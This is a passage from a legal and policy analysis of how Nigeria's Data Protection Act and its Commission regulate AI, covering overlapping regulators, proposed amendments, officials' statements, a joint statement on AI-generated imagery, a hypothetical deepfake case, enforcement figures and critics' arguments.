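Overlap has some advantages. NITDA could act on systems that use no personal data, and a second regulator might notice a problem the first had missed. But each might wait for the other, and a rejected trader would not know where to complain. A written agreement could solve much of this by naming a lead regulator for each type of case and letting one assessment satisfy both regulators. Section 5 of the Act already lets the Commission collaborate with other agencies. The Minister could also press for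 an agreement, because the bill would let the Minister give NITDA policy directives much like those the Commission can receive under the Act.

Another bill would create a National AI Commission, and a third would create a National AI Regulatory Authority. Either body could become a third regulator. A House bill from July 2025, HB 2436, would instead expand the NDPC's work by requiring app developers to register with it and carry out impact assessments every year.

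### Whether the Act would prevail over a later law

Section 63 gives the Act priority over "any other law or enactment" that is inconsistent with it on the processing of personal data. A court would still have to follow a later AI law that clearly overrode the Act, unless that law breached the Constitution, which protects privacy. Although section 63 can be read to include future laws, the Act is an ordinary statute, and the National Assembly cannot use one ordinary statute to stop itself from passing a different one later.

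Section 63 would matter more if the later law were unclear. Courts are generally reluctant to find that one statute has repealed part of another without express wording, and try to give effect to both. Section 63 would give them a strong reason to read an ambiguous AI law as preserving data protection rights.

The digital economy bill mostly supports that reading. It requires AI systems to comply with the Nigeria Data Protection Act and makes its own rule on automated contracts "subject to" that Act. Under the rule, a commercial contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it. An online lender could therefore use software to form a binding contract but would still owe its customers the safeguards in section 37 of the Act.

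Section 12 of the bill is more troublesome. It protects internet intermediaries, such as hosting companies, from liability for other people's information "notwithstanding anything contained in any law for the time being in force". A hosting company could rely on this phrase if someone sued it under the Act over personal data that a user had uploaded. The protection has conditions, including due diligence in following other laws, so the company would not automatically win. Still, the phrase is clear enough that it could override section 63. An express exception for the Act would remove the doubt.

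NITDA's future regulations would threaten the Act less because they would rank below it. Even if NITDA classified small automated loans as low-risk and required no human review, a borrower could still demand one under section 37 if a refusal had a significant effect.

Section 63 is less useful when one law simply adds to another's requirements. If NITDA and the Commission each require an assessment, a company can complete both, so there may be no inconsistency for the section to resolve. The proposed Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill is a harder case. It would require NITDA's approval for every transfer of data abroad, whereas the Act allows transfers on several grounds without prior authorisation, as Adaramola points out. A company could obey both laws by getting approval, but a court could reasonably find them inconsistent because the bill would remove a freedom that the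 Act gives the company.

### The proposal to name AI in the Act

In June 2026, during events for the Act's third anniversary, Olatunji said that the Commission would seek to amend the Act. *NDPC Eyes Data Law Amendment To Address AI, Privacy Concerns* (Ojuokaiye, 2026) reports his argument that the drafters could refer only broadly to emerging technologies, but that the law could now name AI, robotics and big data. He wanted the law to state more clearly what counts as an emerging technology and to give examples, because the technologies keep changing. He also said that people should not leave everything to AI.

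Afolabi Salisu, who chairs the Senate committee on ICT and cybersecurity, had already said that lawmakers were reviewing the Act to keep it relevant to AI and new cybercrime threats. Neither the Commission nor the committee appears to have published draft amendments. Olatunji's remarks therefore describe an intention and do not change anyone's current duties.

The best argument for naming AI in the Act is certainty. Section 65 defines neither AI nor emerging technologies, and the detailed duties to test and monitor AI are in Article 43 of the directive. Putting those duties in the Act would make them harder to challenge and would give the Commission a stronger claim to a role if NITDA became the main AI regulator. Salami and Nwankwo (2024), in *Regulating the privacy aspects of artificial intelligence systems in Nigeria*, also argue that the country's data protection framework might be inadequate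 for AI. They point to systems that find hidden patterns, collect too much data, reuse it for new purposes and are hard to understand.

But those problems can be regulated without naming a technology. Section 37 already applies to a refused loan whether the lender used a neural network or a simple formula. If the section covered only "AI", lenders would have a reason to argue that their software was something else, and Salami and Nwankwo note that the term has no universally agreed definition. A fixed list of technologies would also become outdated. "Big data" has no obvious threshold, and many robots handle no personal data. The digital economy bill adds to the confusion by treating AI and "emerging technologies" as separate categories, while the directive treats AI as an emerging technology.

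The Act could combine the two approaches by keeping rights and duties that apply to any technology, mentioning AI as an example, and stating that the list of examples is not complete. Olatunji's call for examples is compatible with this.

Adding the words "artificial intelligence" to the Act would achieve little, though, if the amendment kept the narrow definition of automated decision-making and still gave people no express right to an explanation. Changing those two points would help a rejected applicant more.

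An amendment could also specify which regulator leads when an AI system uses personal data, which would be more reliable than leaving a court to work it out from section 63. Bills that have not passed when the current National Assembly's term ends in June 2027 would normally have to be introduced again.

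## Statements on generative AI and supervision in practice, 2025 to 2026

With the AI bills still pending, Olatunji and his officers have explained the Commission's views on AI mainly in speeches, conference slides and one international statement. These are not regulations or directives under section 6 of the Act, so they create no duties by themselves. Some repeat duties that the Act or the directive already imposes, and others are only advice or opinion.

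### Speeches and presentations

In September 2025 Olatunji led the Nigerian delegation to the Global Privacy Assembly in Seoul, an annual meeting of data protection authorities. The theme that year was AI in daily life. *Nigeria Joins 95 Countries to Address AI’s Impact on Privacy* (Onyeagoro, 2025) describes meetings with other regulators about cooperation but mentions no position Olatunji took on AI.

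He went further at the 2025 conference of the Lagos chapter of ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, where, according to the NDPC, he described AI regulation in Africa as a work in progress that combines national AI strategies with existing data protection laws. This description is accurate for Nigeria, where the strategy is non-binding and the Act contains the enforceable rules, but it contains no instructions for companies.

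Olatunji's keynote in Nairobi, at the Kenyan launch of the company Smartcomply, was mostly about economics. He listed weak infrastructure, skill shortages, scarce data and fragmented policy among Africa's obstacles. The headline of the NDPC's report on the speech refers to a $1.81 trillion African AI economy by 2030, but the text gives that figure for the global market.

The NDPC's *Advancing Responsible AI* reports that when Lagos Business School proposed working together on AI, he replied that the technology was unavoidable and that developers should build privacy into it from the start. Article 43 of the directive already requires organisations to take privacy by design into account. He also called the Commission's approach "developmental", meaning that it aims to support innovation and growth. This is a policy preference that a company could not use as a defence.

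In spring 2026 Olatunji attended the International Association of Privacy Professionals summit in Washington. The NDPC's *Data as the Cornerstone* (2026) reports that he attended a session on AI governance in Africa. The NDPC's *Governing High-Stakes AI* reports that he attended another on high-stakes systems, but the contribution it describes was about age checks for children online and a Nigerian survey on the subject.

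The most detailed presentation came from Abubakar Mahmud, an officer in the Commission's IT and cybersecurity department, who represented Olatunji at a national AI summit in April 2026. Mahmud sorted AI into four levels of risk:

| Risk | Examples on the slides |
|---|---|
| Low | Basic chatbots, spam filters |
| Medium | Recommendation systems |
| High | Credit scoring, recruitment |
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, manipulation |

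These levels resemble those in the EU's AI Act, but they have no legal force in Nigeria. Neither the Nigeria Data Protection Act nor the directive bans social scoring by name. A chatbot's risk also depends on what people tell it, so the "low" label may understate the risk of a chatbot that collects medical histories.

Mahmud also distinguished the mandatory data privacy impact assessment from a broader "AI system impact assessment", which he called best practice. His comparison puts bias and fairness under the voluntary assessment, although another slide lists bias under the mandatory one. A company that relied on the comparison alone could conclude that checking for bias is optional, but Article 43 requires the mandatory assessment to cover disparate outcomes.

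Some of Mahmud's other points go beyond the Act. He wrote that automated decisions need "explicit" consent and that citizens can request an explanation of AI decisions, but the Act requires only consent and grants no express right to an explanation. He also wrote that the Commission has eight weeks to advise on a high-risk assessment, with a possible six-week extension. Those periods appear in the GDPR but not in section 28 of the Act. His slides end with recommendations for a comprehensive AI law and a dedicated AI governance body. Two months later, Olatunji proposed naming AI in the Act itself.

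Mahmud gave his firmest advice to civil servants at a 2026 conference. According to the NDPC's *Balancing Efficiency and Ethics*, he praised Service-Wise GPT, a government tool, as a way to cut red tape, but warned against letting AI make final decisions about citizens' welfare or civil service staffing. He based the warning on section 37, which is binding. His advice is stricter than the section, which lets a ministry automate such a decision if a written law authorises it and protects the people affected. The advice is still a sound default. Few ministries could rely on consent instead of such a law, since a family that needs a welfare payment is hardly free to refuse consent.

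### The joint statement on AI-generated imagery

On 23 February 2026 the Commission joined other regulators in a statement on AI systems that produce realistic images and videos of identifiable people without their knowledge and consent. A working group of the Global Privacy Assembly coordinated the statement and 61 authorities signed it, according to *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026) from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator.

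The full text is in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint statement on AI-generated imagery and the protection of privacy* (2026). Olatunji signed for Nigeria. The other African countries represented were Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ghana, Kenya and Mauritius. No authority from the United States signed, although American companies make many of the most widely used image generators.

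The signatories name non-consensual intimate images and defamatory depictions as harms, and worry especially about the bullying and exploitation of children and other vulnerable people. They point to image and video generators built into social media platforms, without naming a company. They ask organisations that develop or use such systems to:

- build in strong safeguards against the misuse of personal information and the creation of harmful images, particularly of children
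- explain what the system can do, how they protect people, which uses they allow and what happens to those who misuse it
- give people an accessible way to request the removal of harmful content, and respond rapidly
- strengthen protection for children and provide clear information for them, their parents and their teachers.

The NDPC's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) calls the document a "global directive", which overstates its force. The signatories present these points as principles that "should guide" organisations and acknowledge that legal requirements differ between countries. A Nigerian company that ignored them would break the law only if it also breached the Act, the Commission's own directive or another statute. The statement may still influence how the Commission applies the Act's general duties of fairness and security. The signatories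 also plan to share information about their approaches, including enforcement, where their laws allow it.

The Commission announced its participation on 3 March, according to TechAfrica News' *Nigeria Leads Global Effort on Responsible AI and Privacy Protection* (2026). Digital Times Nigeria's *NDPC, 60 Global Regulators Back AI Imagery Privacy Statement* (2026) reports that Olatunji also directed that audit returns be the yardstick for monitoring responsible uses of AI. Larger organisations already had to file these returns, so the instruction applies to the Commission's monitoring and adds no new duties for them. The return form does not mention AI by name, and the instruction did not change the form.

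### A sexual deepfake under the Act

Suppose a man in Lagos copies a colleague's photograph from social media, uses an online app to turn it into a realistic nude image, and posts the result in a large messaging group. The image is personal data because people can recognise her. A false image can still be personal data, since the Act's accuracy principle implies that personal data can be wrong. The Act also treats information about a person's sex life as sensitive, although the man might argue that a fabricated picture reveals nothing about hers.

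He is a data controller because he decided why and how to use her photograph. Section 3 exempts purely personal or household processing, but that hardly includes sharing the image with a large group, and the exemption does not cover processing that violates someone's right to privacy. He had neither her consent nor any other plausible lawful basis. She could complain to the Commission, sue for damages under section 51, or ask him and any platform hosting the image to erase it.

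The app's operator might argue that it is only a processor acting on the man's instructions. That argument would be weaker if the operator kept her photograph or used it to train its model. Article 43 of the directive applies to both controllers and processors. The operator should therefore have assessed and tested the tool in either role, though an app built to undress people would be very unlikely to pass an honest assessment.

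The Act's main weakness here is that its remedy may come too late. The directive's grievance procedure can take 30 days, and the image could reach everyone she knows in an afternoon. The US Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images, including those made with AI, but the Nigerian Act has no comparable deadline. Its right to human review of automated decisions would not help her either, because no software made a decision about her.

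Enforcement would also be difficult. If the man used an anonymous account, the Commission would have to identify him first, perhaps through a foreign platform. The Act covers foreign companies that process the data of people in Nigeria, but an app operator with no staff or assets there could ignore an order. If he ran a freely downloadable model on his own laptop, the Commission would have no operator to pursue.

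If he had no business revenue, the maximum penalty against him would be ₦2 million, apart from any compensation. Creating the image is not a crime under the Act, so prosecutors would have to use another law, such as the Cybercrimes Act, which covers pornographic messages sent through computer systems. Olatunji's measure would not cover him, because private individuals do not normally file audit returns.

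### Registrations, audits and investigations

According to the NDPC's *Nigeria Data Protection Commission Annual Report 2025*, more organisations registered in 2025 than in 2024, but audit returns and investigations both fell by about 30 per cent.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations of major importance | Not given | Not given | 36,052 | 38,661 |
| Audit returns, period ending that year | Not given | 3,451 | 4,691 | 3,327 |
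| Investigations | 117 | 177 | 213 | 146 |
| "Compliance revenue" | ₦94.4 million | ₦325 million | ₦1.5 billion | ₦4.99 billion |

In the preface, Olatunji nevertheless claims "significant growth" in compliance filings. The registration figures support this, but the figures for returns do not. The 3,327 returns equal about 9 per cent of the number of registered organisations. The compliance rate should be somewhat higher, because smaller organisations that renew their registration are exempt from filing, but the Commission does not publish how many organisations must file a return.

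The sector breakdown adds up to only 2,224 returns, and the Commission does not explain the difference. Finance accounts for 897 of these and the public sector for 42. The Commission could therefore learn something about AI in banks from audit returns, but very little about AI in ministries, including any automated welfare decisions of the kind Mahmud warned against.

The investigation figures are also hard to interpret. In August 2025 the Commission began examining 1,369 organisations, including 795 financial institutions, and gave them 21 days to show that they complied with the Act, according to Nairametrics' *NDPC launches probe into 1369 Nigerian companies over data privacy violations* (2025). The annual report lists only 146 investigations, so the Commission must not have counted each organisation separately.

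According to TechCabal (2025), data breaches related to loan sharks were reported an average of three times a day. At that rate the Commission would receive about 1,100 reports a year, several times its total number of investigations. Most of these borrowers probably did not get an investigation of their own, although one investigation can cover many complaints about the same lender.

IT Pulse reports that 246 concluded investigations led to 11 significant enforcement actions, such as heavy fines and orders to fix problems. The low proportion fits the approach the Commission describes in its annual report as "restorative rather than punitive". The annual report gives no total for fines. "Compliance revenue" more than tripled in 2025, but the Commission does not define the term, so readers cannot assume it means money from penalties.

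No published case appears to have been decided on section 37 or on an organisation's use of AI. The Commission fined the pay-television company MultiChoice ₦766.2 million over consent and transfers of data abroad. The closest case involved Meta, which the Commission ordered to pay $32.8 million in February 2025, partly over behavioural advertising without express consent. Such advertising relies on profiling, but the dispute, which the parties later settled, was about consent rather than automated decisions.

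The lack of cases is surprising because the Commission describes a widespread problem. It writes in the annual report that many controllers seem to make automated decisions without human involvement, a practice it calls "quite notorious in credit scoring". It also strongly suspects that lenders and others have refused people benefits without telling them the real reason. Glory Chidera Madueke quotes the same findings from the Commission's 2024 report in allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026), so the Commission appears to have repeated them a year later without announcing a case.

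The Commission can investigate whenever it suspects a violation, even without a complaint. Some lenders may have changed their practices after private discussions, which would suit the restorative approach. But other lenders learn nothing from a private settlement, and a borrower who was refused a loan would not know to ask for a review.

### The October 2026 interview

On 26 October 2026, the newspaper BusinessDay published an interview in which Olatunji said that the Commission intended to regulate AI and other emerging technologies. EconoTimes reports that he gave no date and identified no draft rule. He also said that any data used to train AI "must be handled responsibly and in accordance with the law". The Act already covers training on personal data, so only the promise of further rules was new, and it created no compliance obligations.

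According to EconoTimes, he also put audit filings and registrations for 2026 at a combined 41,000, up from 630 in the first year, and said this was less than 5 per cent of the expected level. The combined figure doesn't show how many organisations filed returns, which is the number that matters most for his AI yardstick. Registrations alone had reached 38,661 in 2025, so the 41,000 probably consists mostly of registrations built up over several years.

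The percentage is also unclear. If 41,000 is less than 5 per cent, Olatunji must expect more than 820,000 filings and registrations. In May 2024 he spoke of just over 500,000 data controllers, at least 100,000 of which should register, according to Nairametrics' *NDPC why we raised 2024 data protection licence fee to N2 million* (2024). Adesanya reports in *Private Sector Data Compliance at 55%, Public Sector Yet to Reach 20%* that a month later the Commission put compliance at 55 per cent in the private sector and below 20 per cent in the public sector. These figures must measure different things, so they cannot show whether compliance has improved. They suggest that most organisations, including many that may use AI, remain outside the Commission's regular supervision.

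### The critics' case

Several critics argue that Nigerians have little protection when an algorithm gets something wrong. Godwin Agaba Ochube warned in the newspaper Premium Times in June 2026 of escalating harm without a binding AI law. Adetokunbo Abiola argues in *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (allAfrica, 2026) that people cannot enforce their right against automated decisions in practice.

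Abiola describes a trader, Angela Olusola, whose account an automated system froze for 48 to 72 hours after wrongly flagging her transactions as fraud. She could not buy food, pay for transport or restock her business. She would have a good argument that the freeze affected her significantly enough for section 37 to apply. The bank might reply that a contract or a law on financial crime allowed the decision, but it would still have to provide human intervention and let her contest the freeze. Section 37 sets no deadline for this review, so it could come after the freeze had ended and the harm was done.

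Abiola also writes that Nigeria has no equivalent of the EU's mandatory checks on high-risk AI, and that banks need not audit fraud models against local patterns before using them. This is only partly right, because the directive requires an impact assessment and testing for disparate outcomes before a bank uses such a tool, although the bank judges its own results. The EU is also a poor comparison here, because its AI Act excludes fraud detection from the high-risk category for credit scoring.

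Abiola's argument about lending is stronger. A model trained mainly on salaried people in Lagos may treat a market trader's irregular income, cheap phone and frequent SIM changes as signs of risk. Abiola gives no figures for how often this happens, but the mechanism is plausible. The directive lists financial difficulty among the factors that make people vulnerable, so a lender should examine this effect in its assessment. The Commission has not published evidence that any lender has done so.

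The Commission can fairly say that it has done more than the phrase "regulatory void" suggests. It has issued binding rules for AI, imposed large fines for other privacy violations, created a standard grievance form and had the Act translated into Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. These steps make it easier for people to learn their rights and complain. They help much less when people do not know that software made a decision about them, which the Commission says is common.

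Madueke focuses on public services and asks what would make human review meaningful. She reasons that an official who cannot examine how a supplier's model reached its result can do little more than approve it. She therefore wants government contracts to guarantee access to that information and ministries to employ people who can test the systems. The directive's impact assessments and data processing agreements could support these demands, but neither the Act, the directive, nor Mahmud's advice to keep a "human in the loop" defines an adequate review.
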